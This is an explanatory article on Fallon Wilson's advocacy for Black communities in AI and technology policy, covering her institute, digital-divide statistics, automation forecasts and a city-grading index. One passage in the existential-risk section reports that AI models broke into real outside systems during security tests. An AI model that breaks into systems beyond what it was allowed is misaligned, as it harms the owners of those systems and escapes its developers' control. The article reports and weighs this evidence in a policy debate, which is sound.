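# Fallon Wilson on Black communities, AI policy and the future of technology

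## Fallon Wilson's career and the founding of the institute

Fallon S. Wilson is an American social scientist and technology policy advocate who co-founded the #BlackTechFutures Research Institute at Stillman College in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. Wilson argues that Black Americans cannot share in an economy built on artificial intelligence (AI) while many of them lack home internet, a computer and the skills to use both. She also argues that Black churches and historically Black colleges should lead efforts to change this, because Black communities already organise through them.

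The digital divide is the gap between people who have home internet, a computer and digital skills and people who do not. Digital equity means that everyone has the access, devices and skills they need to take part in society and the economy. Estimates of the divide vary a little with the year and the measure. Word In Black's *When It Comes to Tech, We Are Who We've Been Waiting For* (2023) reports that 34 percent of Black adults have no home broadband, citing the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank. Wilson has given figures between 29 and 33 percent.

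Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) are about a hundred US institutions founded to educate Black students when other colleges excluded them. Wilson treats HBCUs and churches as anchor institutions, long-standing local bodies through which a community can organise. Her central term, the Black tech ecosystem, covers the local schools, colleges, churches, activists, firms and funders that together shape how Black people fare with technology.

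Wilson places herself in public interest technology, a field that applies technology expertise to the public good, with backing from foundations and universities. In New America's *On Building Social Justice Tech Pathways for Black Students* (2021), she wrote that studying the field involves understanding policy questions such as net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike) as well as learning to code. In a later essay for Tech Policy Press, *The Public Interest Technology Field Must Embrace Blackness, Faith, Justice*, she ranked understanding justice above understanding technology.

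Two federal programmes matter to her policy work. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion fund mainly for building internet networks. The Digital Equity Act of 2021 set aside $2.75 billion for digital skills, devices and adoption (getting people to use internet service already available to them).

### Houston, Spelman and Chicago

Wilson grew up in Houston in the 1980s. Her father, a high school graduate whom she calls "a natural-born mechanic", lost his job at a local car plant as the work moved overseas, and the family fell below the poverty line. She tells the story in MIT Solve's *#BlackTechFutures Research Institute*, an application to a social venture competition from around 2021, and says it taught her early how much power jobs have over people. VentureBeat's 2020 profile, *What a Black tech movement might look like*, calls Nashville her native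 city, probably because she built her career there, but her own account is the better evidence.

Wilson traces her concern with automation to her father's loss of his factory job. The link is an analogy, since by her account the plant's work moved abroad and no machine replaced him. In both cases, a family with one wage and no savings suffers from a decision it had no part in. The application also states that automation will take 70 percent of Black people's low-skill jobs, but gives no date. *Why Joy is Central to Creating a Black Tech Future* (The Plug, 2022) cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that 42 percent of the Black labour force held jobs that automation could affect by 2030. This is a much weaker claim, because a job can be affected without being lost, and it covers a different group of workers.

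Wilson earned a bachelor's degree in political science at Spelman College, an HBCU for women in Atlanta, and then two degrees at the University of Chicago. Tech Policy Press' *Fallon S. Wilson* lists these as a master's in political science and a doctorate in social service administration, the academic side of social work. "Political scientist" therefore describes only part of her training. In her New America essay she writes "as a social worker", and her thesis was about learning environments in which Black and Brown girls and trans girls could achieve. None of her training was technical. In *Leading the Field*, an interview with Code for America, she says "I'm a researcher, I don't code" and describes her role as translating technology for her community.

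### Nashville and the turn to technology

Wilson came to technology by accident. While she was writing her dissertation and needed money, the president of American Baptist College, an HBCU in Nashville, asked her to teach a technology class. The college is small and has a long civil rights history, and its graduates include the congressman John Lewis. The class coincided with the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, and Wilson watched protesters use mobile phones to organise against dictatorships. The uprisings and the college's activist culture "helped me to understand the need for tech in community empowerment", she says in The EDU Ledger's *#BlackTechFutures Builds Connection Between Technology, Equity, and HBCUs*.

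She stayed on at the college in two posts. As director of a programme that added social justice to the usual science and arts subjects, she brought a Google education executive to speak to 300 graduating high school seniors in April 2016, and a Snapchat engineer to speak to 1,500 a year later. As assistant vice president, she set up the college's fundraising office. Much of her later work also consists of fundraising, bringing foundation money to Black institutions.

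In 2016 she also attended her first summit of Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, and was one of only a few Black people in the room. Wilson dates her idea for an institute to this period. She told Code for America that other groups were raising venture capital for Black founders or training Black programmers, but nobody was studying how technology was changing life in Black neighbourhoods. She gave the example of a 70-year-old Black woman who has no computer at home but has to live in a world with AI.

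By 2017 Wilson was co-founder and chief executive of Black in Tech Nashville, which tried to connect the city's Black technology workers and organisations, according to a speaker biography from the conference organiser Tech Inclusion. She then became research director of Black Tech Mecca, a think tank that assesses how well cities support Black people in technology. MMTC (2021), announcing a later appointment, also calls her a co-founder of Black Tech Mecca, but the other biographies mention only the research post. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Fallon Wilson, Ph.D*, she developed a framework there for assessing Black tech ecosystems. Her institute's later index for grading cities grew out of that framework.

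### The 2019 talk

In June 2019 Wilson gave a 15-minute talk, "Stop Ignoring Black Women and Hear Our Tech Prophecies", at TEDxNashville, a local offshoot of the TED conferences. The talk is the earliest full statement of her programme. She drew on scripture and civil rights history to discuss the digital divide, automation and AI. She asked the audience to pay attention to Black women already working on these problems, including Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and Timnit Gebru, then a co-lead of AI ethics at Google.

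Wilson's goal was "a national unified Black tech ecosystem reminiscent of Black Wall Street". Black Wall Street was Greenwood, a prosperous Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, that a white mob burned down in 1921. She also invoked Wakanda, the technologically advanced African country in the Black Panther comics and films. Black people owned the institutions in both places, and building such institutions is a different aim from getting more Black staff into existing companies.

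In a speech in Oakland later in 2019, Wilson said that diversity programmes at technology companies "will never eradicate structural racism". As evidence, she told VentureBeat that figures on the make-up of Silicon Valley workforces had barely changed by 2020, although civil rights leaders including Jesse Jackson had pressed firms to publish them in 2014. She expected the companies' statements of support after the police killing of George Floyd to bring just as little change.

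Wilson proposed coordination within the Black tech ecosystem, which she divided into five parts: schools, colleges, Black faith communities, data and activist groups, and organisations that support Black start-ups. She thought each did useful work, but that people in one part were too busy to help people in another. In 2020 she told VentureBeat that she was launching a National Black Tech Ecosystem Association in which they could share information, write policy and, if necessary, protest. Her biographies from 2021 onward do not mention the association, and the research institute became the main way she pursued the idea.

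### The institute at Stillman

Wilson founded the institute in 2020 with Melissa Brown-Sims. The Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship, provided the launch money, a grant that The Plug put at nearly $400,000. The foundation's *Previous Knowledge Challenge Grantees* gives no amount, but it lists Stillman College as the recipient and the purpose as increasing "the diversity of research on Black technology ecosystems".

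Stillman is a small HBCU that Presbyterians founded to train Black men for the ministry. The EDU Ledger reported that its president at the time, Cynthia Warrick, and its business dean, Isaac McCoy, both wanted the institute, and that the college took very little of the grant for itself. (Host universities commonly keep a share of research grants to cover their costs.) McCoy's reason was that HBCUs should not only produce Black graduates for the technology industry but also help shape the "policies, resources, structures, and environments" those graduates enter. He also gave a more practical reason in Stillman College's *Stillman a premier partner for Black Tech Policy Week*: the institute brought the faculty joint research, data and contacts.

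Wilson saw the arrangement as a model for other HBCUs. Large technology companies were offering them millions of dollars. She supported those pledges but told college presidents to read the fine print, because a company always wants a return. Stillman had instead brought in a Black-owned idea backed by foundation money. Wilson is an interested party, since the idea was hers.

Wilson told The Plug that she put a hashtag in the institute's name because she wanted a searchable digital archive. If machines a century from now learn about the past from datasets, she wants those datasets to include a record of an organisation that worked on Black futures. She connects this with "Black joy datasets", which could train machines to represent Black people as more than a list of deficits. She also uses "Black joy" as a rule for designing research that puts Black people at the centre of its questions,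 methods and remedies.

The institute first worked in Birmingham, Nashville, Memphis and Houston. In each city the team assessed local conditions, found community leaders and social justice practitioners, taught them about technology policy and connected them with a nearby HBCU, predominantly Black institution or community college. By the time of the MIT Solve application, the institute was working with 25 organisations across the four cities. According to the application, all of the institute's fellows felt able to tackle racial disparities in technology through research and policy. This measures morale among people who had chosen to join, and gives little indication of whether anything in the cities had changed.

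A later grant from the Luce Foundation paid for focus groups on how Black religious communities talk about technology, which were intended to lead to a multifaith curriculum for clergy and congregations. Stillman College announced that the Mozilla Foundation had also given $150,000 for AI education at the college, which Wilson would lead and which was due to start in 2024. By February 2024 she was also a senior fellow at the college's centre for responsible technology, and her team included a research director, a data scientist, a research writer and an HBCU strategist, according to Stillman College's *Stillman Team Honored with Anthem Award* (2024).

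The Kauffman and Mozilla grants total about $550,000, a modest sum for a group with national aims, and both were for particular projects. Wilson told Code for America that the institute needed $10 million over five years, free of conditions, to start a social movement. She had warned in 2022 that the money going to Black institutions after George Floyd's death would probably be "fleeting", because donors give in episodes and then forget why they gave.

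### Black Tech Policy Week

The #BlackTechFutures Research Institute's main public event is Black Tech Policy Week, a series of online panels. The first, which The Plug dates to 2020, was partly funded by Kauffman. The institute announced that it would cover the difficulties cities and organisations face in making fair technology policy, and how those policies affect Black lives.

The 2022 edition ran from April 25 to 29 and was free. Its evening sessions covered federal funding, Black women in technology, telehealth and how HBCUs could contribute to public interest technology. Comcast, one of the largest US internet providers, was the anchor sponsor. *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education*, now The EDU Ledger, was the media sponsor, so its warm account of the institute comes from a partner in the event.

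Wilson thought the work on biased algorithms that dominated university centres on technology ethics was necessary but too narrow, and much of the programme dealt with other issues. She wanted to know what happens to people without bank accounts as shops stop taking cash, and who sees the data when a city installs traffic sensors and passes the results to the police. Asked whether the policy week fulfilled the vision of her 2019 talk, she said it was only "the seeding of the prophecy". To fulfil it would take a national network of people in many cities, working to a common agenda and able to answer such questions together.

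### National policy work and the position in 2026

Wilson joined the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council (MMTC), a Washington advocacy group, as vice president of policy in January 2021. Her role covered AI, data privacy, civil rights, broadband and media ownership. MMTC's president, Maurita Coley, and its board chair had already worked with her on an advisory committee of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Through MMTC, she launched a church campaign for broadband that became the national coalition Black Churches 4 Digital Equity.

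Wilson has also coordinated with Barbara Lee and Emanuel Cleaver, co-chairs of the Congressional Black Caucus's technology initiative, to present her research as a plan for closing the digital divide with money from BEAD, the Digital Equity Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. During the pandemic she started a digital inclusion taskforce in Nashville, and within seven months she had raised the money for a citywide study of internet access and launched the study. *Dr. Fallon Wilson*, a Network X Americas conference profile, describes both efforts.

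Many online biographies of Wilson are years old and describe her past roles in the present tense. The table gives the dates when sources, including PITUN2020's 2020 conference biography *Fallon Wilson*, list her in each public role. Most of the bodies in the table advise governments and do not make rules.

| Body | Wilson's role | Dates on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected Nashville, the city's "smart city" group | Co-chair | 2017 to about 2022 | Tech Inclusion; Progressive Policy Institute |
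| Tennessee Higher Education Commission, HBCU Success board | Chair | 2020 to about 2022 | PITUN2020; Progressive Policy Institute |
| Tennessee Future of Work Taskforce | Board member | 2020 to about 2022 | PITUN2020; Progressive Policy Institute |
| FCC Advisory Committee on Diversity and Digital Empowerment | Member | 2020 to January 2021 | PITUN2020; MMTC |
| FCC Communications Equity and Diversity Council | Chair of the subgroup on digital inclusion and anchor institutions | About 2022; over by 2025 | Progressive Policy Institute; Network X Americas |
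| Tennessee Digital Opportunity Taskforce | Member | About 2025 | Network X Americas |

Wilson's two main posts are documented until mid-2025. MMTC's *Upcoming Events* lists her as vice president in its entries for the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025 and a panel on the digital divide in Dallas on May 20. The profile for the Dallas conference names her as co-founder and lead principal investigator of the institute. It is unconfirmed whether she still held either post in late 2026 or how active the institute is now.

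## The argument for including Black communities in AI policy

Wilson made her case on AI in two essays. Wilson (2023), in *Critical Moment Arrives for Achieving an Equitable Digital Future*, responded to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT. The fuller version is her April 2024 essay for Tech Policy Press on public interest technology. Her argument there has five steps:

1. AI will change work, health care and daily life, and people need an internet connection, a computer and digital skills to benefit.
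2. Many Black Americans lack at least one of these.
3. AI policy that takes access for granted therefore leaves them out.
4. People who understand injustice can lead a movement about a technology without knowing how the technology works.
5. Foundations and governments should therefore give money and authority to Black institutions, where people already have that understanding.

The 2023 essay contains only the first three steps. Wilson ended it by urging states to spend federal broadband money fairly and offered her institute's index of cities as a guide. In 2024 she added the last two steps and addressed them to public interest technologists, many of them former executives and engineers. She accused the field of assuming that everyone has fast internet, a home computer and the skills to use AI software, and that federal broadband money would "magically" close the digital divide.

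She concluded that there is "no 'artificial intelligence' future without digital equity". If this means that people without home broadband cannot use AI, survey data from 2026 contradict it, but they do not rule out the weaker claim that people with poor access get less out of AI.

### Internet access and AI use

In the 2024 essay Wilson wrote, without giving a source, that 31 percent of Black Americans "don't have internet". That figure is much too high for people who are offline altogether, since 93 percent of Black adults use the internet, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). It is close to the share of Black adults without a home broadband subscription, which Pew put at 32 percent in 2023 and 27 percent in 2024. Her 2023 essay has a similar but smaller problem. She wrote that 29 percent of Black adults had no home internet connection,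 which matches Pew's 2021 figure for those without home broadband, many of whom go online by phone.

Her figure for the rural South is sounder. She wrote that 38 percent of Black Americans in the "Black Rural Belt" have no internet. The Joint Center (2021) studied 152 rural Southern counties where at least 35 percent of the population is Black, and found that 38 percent of Black residents had no internet access at home. The figure was 23 percent for White residents of the same counties and 22 percent for Black Americans nationally, well below Wilson's 31. One in four Black residents of these counties could not buy high-speed service at any price. McKinsey's *Closing the digital divide in Black America* blurred the same distinction in the opposite direction by reporting the Joint Center's "no home internet" as "no broadband".

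Wilson's third number, that half of Black workers have limited or no digital skills, is accurate but old. It comes from the National Skills Coalition's *Applying a racial equity lens to digital literacy*, a 2020 fact sheet that used tests from 2012 to 2014. The data were about a decade old when Wilson cited them, and they predate chatbots that accept requests in ordinary language. In those tests, 17 percent of Black workers had no digital skills and 33 percent had limited ones, compared with 9 and 14 percent of White workers. A worker with limited skills would struggle to sort five emails into existing folders. The "no skills" group included people who had never used a computer, declined to take the test on one, or failed basic tasks such as using a mouse.

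Newer surveys measure AI use directly. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. The first three rows of the table come from Pew's internet survey and the last three from the AI survey.

| Share of US adults, 2026 | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | 93% | 97% |
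| Subscribe to broadband at home | 72% | 82% |
| Own a smartphone but have no home broadband | 19% | 13% |
| Use AI chatbots | 49% | 46% |
| Use AI chatbots daily | 24% | 20% |
| Use AI chatbots for work (employed adults only) | 36% | 36% |

Black adults are less likely than White adults to have home broadband but no less likely to use chatbots. Among teenagers, 68 percent of Black and Hispanic teens use chatbots, compared with 58 percent of White teens, according to another Pew survey reported by Dataconomy. A phone is evidently enough to start using AI, so the strong form of Wilson's third step does not hold.

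The weaker form of the argument is harder to dismiss. Pew asked whether people use chatbots, but a person can use one every day without gaining much from it. The National Skills Coalition describes workers who can text a photo but cannot upload a job application, and it links these uneven skills to relying on a phone. McKinsey reports that 69 percent of Black Americans have a desktop or laptop computer, compared with 80 percent of White Americans. Wilson asked Code for America how anyone learns to code or to spot a deepfake without a computer at home. Coding on a phone is possible but miserable. National averages also hide the people she worries about most, such as the 70-year-old woman in her example who has no computer. Among Americans of all races aged 65 and over, 11 percent do not use the internet.

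Home broadband access differs more by income than by race. In 2026, 57 percent of adults in households earning under $30,000 had home broadband, compared with 92 percent in households earning $100,000 or more. This 35-point gap is more than three times the gap between Black and White adults. McClain and Bishop (2026), in *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides*, call income one of the biggest and most consistent divides in home internet access. A subsidy for poor households would therefore do much of what Wilson wants without mentioning race. But it would not help rural residents who have no provider, or give Black institutions any say in how governments spend the money.

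### Automation and jobs

Wilson's case is urgent partly because she expects AI to destroy jobs that Black workers hold. In 2023, citing McKinsey, she said that Black workers, many of them in support roles, are more likely to lose their jobs to automation. Her institute's figure of 70 percent of low-skill jobs and McKinsey's figure of 42 percent of the Black labour force are both forecasts. McKinsey published its estimate in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when people expected automation to affect a different mix of tasks.

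The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and little of it concerns race. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and their comparison is about age. In *AI Boom Threatens Black Rural Workers*, Brown (2026) reports that, according to new research, the growth of AI in the South could displace Black workers. Neither finding shows that Black workers have lost more than others, though Wilson may be right that they will.

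### Organisers without technical training

In her fourth step, Wilson turns to history. In 1925 A. Philip Randolph founded the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a union for the Black attendants on Pullman's sleeping cars, whom white unions excluded. Wilson points out that the porters did not need to know why a powerful locomotive requires a large firebox. In 1955 Jo Ann Robinson of the Women's Political Council and Edgar Nixon, a porter and union leader, organised the Montgomery bus boycott without training in how buses work. "They were experts in justice," Wilson says of both groups.

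Wilson's history is broadly right, with some slips. She counts Randolph among the porters, but he was a magazine editor whom Pullman could not fire for organising. She is right to put Robinson and other Black women at the centre of the Montgomery bus boycott, which people usually tell as a story about Martin Luther King Jr. Both campaigns also needed legal specialists. The porters won their first contract in 1937, after a change in federal labour law, and a lawsuit ended segregated seating on Montgomery's buses.

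Wilson's third case is Jesse Jackson's 2014 campaign for technology companies to publish their workforce figures. (She calls him "Jesse Jackson Jr.", which is the name of his son, a former congressman.) In the 2024 essay she credits Jackson with making a decade of diversity programmes possible. But in 2020 she complained to VentureBeat that the figures had hardly changed, and blamed the companies' attitude to Black expertise: "They do not value it, so they'll easily throw money at it". The two accounts are compatible if Jackson got the companies to publish their figures and they then did little in response. In that case, the example shows only that a campaigner without technical training can get technology companies to disclose information, not that he can change whom they hire.

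A larger difficulty is that injustice by software can be harder to see. Porters knew their pay and hours, and bus passengers knew where they had to sit, but a job applicant rejected by a computer program may never learn that software made the decision, let alone how it treated everyone else. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. People who were misclassified might have complained, but only a systematic test could show how unevenly the errors fell.

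*Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025) describes a similar case in medicine, where algorithms used past hospital spending to estimate how ill patients were and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Individual patients could not have noticed this on their own.

Wilson replies that technical skill matters but is not enough. She calls expertise in science and computing important, and she praises earlier campaigners for using "science in the service of freedom". In her 2019 talk, she had already told audiences to listen to Buolamwini and Gebru. But she objects to a definition of public interest technology as the application of "technology expertise", which leaves no obvious place for a social worker like her. That definition also excludes most Black people, since by the figures she cites Black students earn 7 percent of bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering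 and mathematics. She wants the field to value organising and an understanding of social justice as highly as engineering.

Later events support this modest version. The *Gender Shades* audit provided the evidence in 2018, but IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to US police only in June 2020, when mass protests over George Floyd's killing created much of the pressure to do so.

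The campaign against predictive policing in Los Angeles is probably a better precedent for Wilson's argument than trains or buses. According to *Advancing Equity and Reimagining Technology*, a policy agenda from the online racial justice organisation Color Of Change, public pressure forced the city's police to end Operation LASER and PredPol, two programmes for predicting crime. The police department said it dropped PredPol because of budget cuts, but residents had campaigned against it for years. People without technical training can lead such a campaign and choose its aims, but they need technical allies to find the harms that residents can't observe themselves.

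### Existential risk and foundation money

In the 2024 essay, Wilson complains that foundations keep creating funds for "AI threats and opportunities" while states and cities struggle to pay for their digital equity plans. She also accuses technology leaders of "fear-mongering" about existential risk, the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humanity.

Besides her complaint about existential risk, Wilson thinks the "endless regulation fight" with technology companies also exhausts advocates and lets them forget the digital divide. That fight includes work on biased algorithms, which many people who share her politics see as the urgent alternative to worrying about extinction. Wilson wants broadband and laptops to get higher priority than either camp has given them.

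Wilson offers no totals for foundation spending, so it is hard to tell whether AI funds have taken money from digital equity or added to what foundations give. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the related claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against distraction among the public, but the experiments did not study foundation boards, which have fixed budgets.

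The charge of fear-mongering has also become harder to defend. In September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). These incidents were nowhere near an extinction threat, but AI systems acting outside their developers' control are no longer hypothetical. Executives aren't the only people uneasy about AI, and Gottfried and colleagues found that more than half of Black adults think it is advancing too quickly.

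### AI that "loved Black people"

Wilson's hopes for AI are as strong as her complaints. In her interview with Code for America, she imagined "a world where AI loved Black people" and said it would look like freedom. She thinks machines are no worse than the people who program them and are still very far from loving Black people. In the 2024 essay, she imagines machines that greet Black people as living people and "not as data deficits in their code".

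The "Black joy datasets" that Wilson proposed in The Plug are the closest she has come to a technical plan. A model trained on data in which Black people appear mostly in connection with crime, poverty and illness will tend to reproduce those associations, and a fuller record of Black life could weaken them. She has not specified what the datasets would contain, who would own them or how developers would use them.

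Better data would not solve every problem Wilson raises. She objects to police surveillance, including robot dogs and city sensors that feed data to the police. A camera that recognises Black faces more accurately would make fewer false matches, but it would also track Black people more effectively, and better training data would not resolve whether the police should have the camera at all. Djanegara, Zhang and colleagues likewise argue in *Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* that better data alone cannot remove racial bias, because bias can enter at any stage, from choosing the problem to using the finished system.

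Wilson would leave much of the vision to public debate. She imagines a national Black tech ecosystem reviving the dispute between W. E. B. Du Bois, who championed higher education, and Booker T. Washington, who favoured practical trades. People would now debate whether Black communities should invest in solar panels and digital fabrication or in machine learning. She also wants clergy to explain AI in sermons, because congregations are used to discussing things they cannot see.

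### Other Black AI policy agendas

In her essay, Wilson asks funders, governments and companies to pay for different work and to redefine a professional field. She does not propose rules for AI systems in the essay, so a city could do everything she asks there and still buy crime-prediction software.

Color Of Change focuses on such rules. It wants Congress to make companies check automated decisions in housing, jobs and credit for harm, and to pass a privacy law with civil rights protections. It would ban police use of facial recognition and the use of AI in predictive policing, sentencing and parole. Like Wilson, it is also concerned about access. It cites the same 38 percent figure for the rural South and calls for full funding of the Digital Equity Act.

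Color Of Change and Wilson disagree about skills. Color Of Change lists the idea that a lack of digital skills is the biggest problem in Black communities among the "misleading narratives" that block reform, because it distracts from the lack of money and infrastructure. It also says technology literacy programmes can shift blame from companies to users. This criticism only partly applies to Wilson, since she puts internet access and computers alongside skills and blames institutions for the gap. But her 2023 essay does treat workers' lack of skills as a main reason why Black communities are unprepared for AI, and training workers will not make a biased hiring program fair.

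Djanegara and colleagues wrote their February 2024 paper, a collaboration between Stanford University and the organisation Black in AI, to inform the Congressional Black Caucus about generative AI, medicine and education, and left the choice of regulations to policymakers. They suggest that generative AI may be especially useful to workers who start with fewer skills. If so, the people in Wilson's second step have the most to gain from good access.

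By late 2026 other Black leaders were putting skills first. The civil rights leader Al Sharpton (2026), in *We must be AI fluent — or be left behind*, and Ellis (2026), in *Closing the AI Divide for Communities of Color*, both call for AI literacy so that a new technology does not leave their communities behind again. The emphasis on skills fits the survey data better than Wilson's 31 percent does, because about half of Black adults already use chatbots. Guillemet and Korpan want libraries, faith groups and Black-led media to teach AI literacy, which is close to Wilson's plan, but they also want independent audits and a pause on police facial recognition. Their survey covered only 58 Black women, recruited through personal and community networks, so its percentages are weak evidence about Black women in general. Of these women, 73 percent wanted to use AI in their jobs and 15 percent supported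 police use of it.

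## The Black Tech Ecosystem Index and the city reports

AI literacy classes address one point on the path from school to a job. Wilson wants to measure the whole path, city by city. Her main tool is the Black Tech Ecosystem Index, which gives a city a letter grade.

### Why Wilson measures whole cities

Wilson's reasoning is spread across her work. In her essay for New America, she describes underfunded schools that put Black students in basic maths courses, so few go on to study computing. In her application to MIT Solve, she adds that public schools lack computer science classes and that employers recruit in biased ways. She told VentureBeat that money is short for people who want to start a company. Each stage reduces the number of people who reach the next, so the losses compound.

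In an invented example, the path has four stages (school, college, hiring and start-up), and Black residents get through each at 80 percent of the white rate. They therefore reach the end at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, of the white rate. If a city closes the gap at one stage, the figure rises to only 51 percent. Closing that gap is still worthwhile, because it increases the number of Black residents who finish by a quarter, whatever happens at the other stages. The argument is therefore a good reason to look at every stage, but it doesn't justify dismissing a programme that works on only one.

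Other organisations have reached a similar view. Kapor Center's *The Black Tech Ecosystem* follows Black representation through four stages of what it and Wilson both call the "Leaky Tech Pipeline". The Black share of the national tech workforce has barely changed in a decade. Federal figures from 2016 put it at 7 percent, and BlackPressUSA's *Can Black Houston Create a Black Tech Corridor?* gives 7.4 percent for 2025, when Black workers made up 12.7 percent of the whole workforce. Many of these tech jobs are also lower-level. According to NAACP's *State of Tech Diversity*, most Black people in computing work as support specialists.

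### Social justice as a way into technology

In the 2021 New America essay, Wilson says many Black students go into counselling, social work and community organising, which she calls "low-earning, but community empowering" careers. She thinks they do so partly from conviction and partly because their schools never prepared them for anything mathematical. She proposes showing them in college that technology can be social justice work too.

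She suggests courses in which students take apart biased algorithms or use crowdfunding to pay poor families' water bills. She also cites as a model the National Bail Out Collective, which organises online to pay bail for arrested Black mothers. Schools of social work would teach how governments use technology to deliver benefits and health services, and partnerships with groups such as Code for America would introduce students to employers.

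The idea is plausible but untested. Wilson gives no evidence that students would change course, and no estimate of how many such jobs exist or what they pay. She also points out that some schools offer no advanced maths, and their students would have to catch up before they could analyse an algorithm. Policy and organising jobs need less maths, but steering students into them would not fix the gap in schooling for later students.

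### From Black Tech Mecca's framework to the index

The index began in Chicago. Fabian Elliott moved there and asked local leaders whether the city could become a major Black tech hub. Most said yes, but none could show that it was making progress. Elliott founded Black Tech Mecca to measure that progress, and the organization worked with researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago to publish a method in *Black Tech Ecosystems* (2017). Wilson is not among the listed contributors, so the framework she developed at Black Tech Mecca was probably a later version.

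The 2017 framework has three pillars: education and training, corporate employment, and entrepreneurship. It then lists 13 characteristics of a healthy ecosystem. Four come from the Kauffman Foundation, which later paid for the launch of Wilson's institute:

- **Density:** a critical mass of Black start-ups and Black-owned technology companies.
- **Fluidity:** enough openings for Black workers to advance by changing jobs within the region.
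- **Connectivity:** strong links between Black people in technology, their projects and sources of support.
- **Diversity:** a variety of technology jobs across several industries.

The other nine include mentors, broadband, investment and career progression. To measure all this, the framework proposes 11 kinds of evidence, such as Black graduation rates and the number of Black-owned technology firms. Federal statistics cover some of them, but researchers would have to collect four locally. Much of the existing data does not separate Black people from other groups, and in technology the category "minority" mostly means Asian Americans.

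Black Tech Mecca argued that Black underrepresentation is "not merely a pipeline problem": a shortage of qualified graduates does not fully explain it. Its figures support this claim. Among recent graduates in computer science and engineering, 16 percent of Black graduates went into technology jobs, compared with 19 percent of white and 40 percent of Asian American graduates. Black graduates were twice as likely as white graduates to work in office jobs such as administrative support.

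The report later goes further, citing a strong indication that the pipeline is not at fault, but the same figures contradict this. Black people were 14 percent of the population and only 6 percent of these graduates. Relative to white people, their representation fell much more before graduation than in hiring.

In 2020, Wilson divided the ecosystem into five parts, adding churches and activists to the Chicago framework and dropping corporate employers. This fits her view that large technology companies will not change much. Leaving employers out of a measure of a city would be odd, though, since most people who work in technology work for someone else. The published descriptions of the index do not show whether it also leaves them out.

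### The index and the four reports

The index covers Birmingham, Nashville, Memphis and Houston, the institute's first four cities. Yates (2020) reported in *#Black Tech Futures Research Institute launches in Memphis* that the Memphis partners were LeMoyne-Owen College, an HBCU; CodeCrew, which teaches programming; and Epicenter, which supports entrepreneurs. The MIT Solve application, from about 2021, already describes the institute as scoring cities with an index.

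The public launch came in April 2023, with a week of online evening events about the four cities. The index is meant to show how well placed Black people and institutions are for the current digital economy and a more automated one. According to Stillman College's *Stillman BTF Institute to host digital infrastructure learning event this week*, it uses 57 indicators and 160 metrics. An indicator is normally something the researchers want to know about, such as internet access, and a metric is a number that measures it, such as the share of Black households with an internet subscription.

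Each city has its own report, titled *Dreaming of a Black Tech Future*, which gives the city a letter grade, names local organisations already working on the digital divide, and recommends ways to build on their work and to spend federal broadband and digital equity money. Neither Stillman College's announcement nor Wilson's essay three months later gives the four grades, the indicators, their weights or a finding about any one city, so they don't show how cities such as Memphis and Houston compare.

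### What a letter grade depends on

To turn 160 metrics into one letter grade, researchers usually put every metric on a common scale, such as 0 to 100. They then combine the metrics into indicator scores, weight and add those scores, and set the cutoffs between letter grades. Each step involves a choice, and the choice of weights can reverse a result.

The table shows two invented cities scored on only two things. A total of 70 to 79 earns a B and a total of 60 to 69 earns a C.

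| Invented city | Internet and computers | Start-up funding | Total if internet counts for 70% | Total if funding counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 90 | 50 | 78 (B) | 62 (C) |
| Southtown | 60 | 80 | 66 (C) | 74 (B) |

Only the weights differ between the last two columns. Someone who thinks broadband comes first, as Wilson does, would prefer Northtown, and an investor might prefer Southtown. The grades also depend on the boundaries. If a B started at 80, both cities would get a C under either set of weights.

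Real rankings of the same cities differ in this way. In *Tennessee places two metros on list of top tech cities*, Ballard (2024) reported a ranking by the website Cloudwards that put Nashville in the top quarter. In *New York University ranks 55 largest cities in U.S*, Ballard (2025) reported an index of receptivity to new technology that placed Nashville 28th of 55. Memphis came near the bottom of both, which suggests that its position depends less on the method than Nashville's does. Both rankings cover technology in general, so they do not indicate what grades Wilson's index gave.

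A reader also needs to know whether the index measures Black residents' outcomes or the gap between those outcomes and other groups'. If 60 percent of both Black and white households in a city have broadband, the city has no racial gap, but its Black residents are worse off than those in a city where 80 percent of Black households and 95 percent of white households have it. Black Tech Mecca's framework mostly measures parity with other groups, but Wilson's policy aims, which include getting every household online, require measuring the outcomes themselves.

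A weighted average also conflicts with Wilson's argument that losses compound, because it lets a high score at one stage make up for a low score at another. If losses multiply, it shouldn't, since good start-up funding is little use in a city whose schools produce no programmers. With equal weights, Northtown and Southtown both average 70. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, gives Northtown 67 and Southtown 69, because Northtown's scores are further apart. The United Nations changed its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 for a similar reason. If Wilson's index uses a simple average, its grades do not reflect compounding, which is her best argument for having the index.

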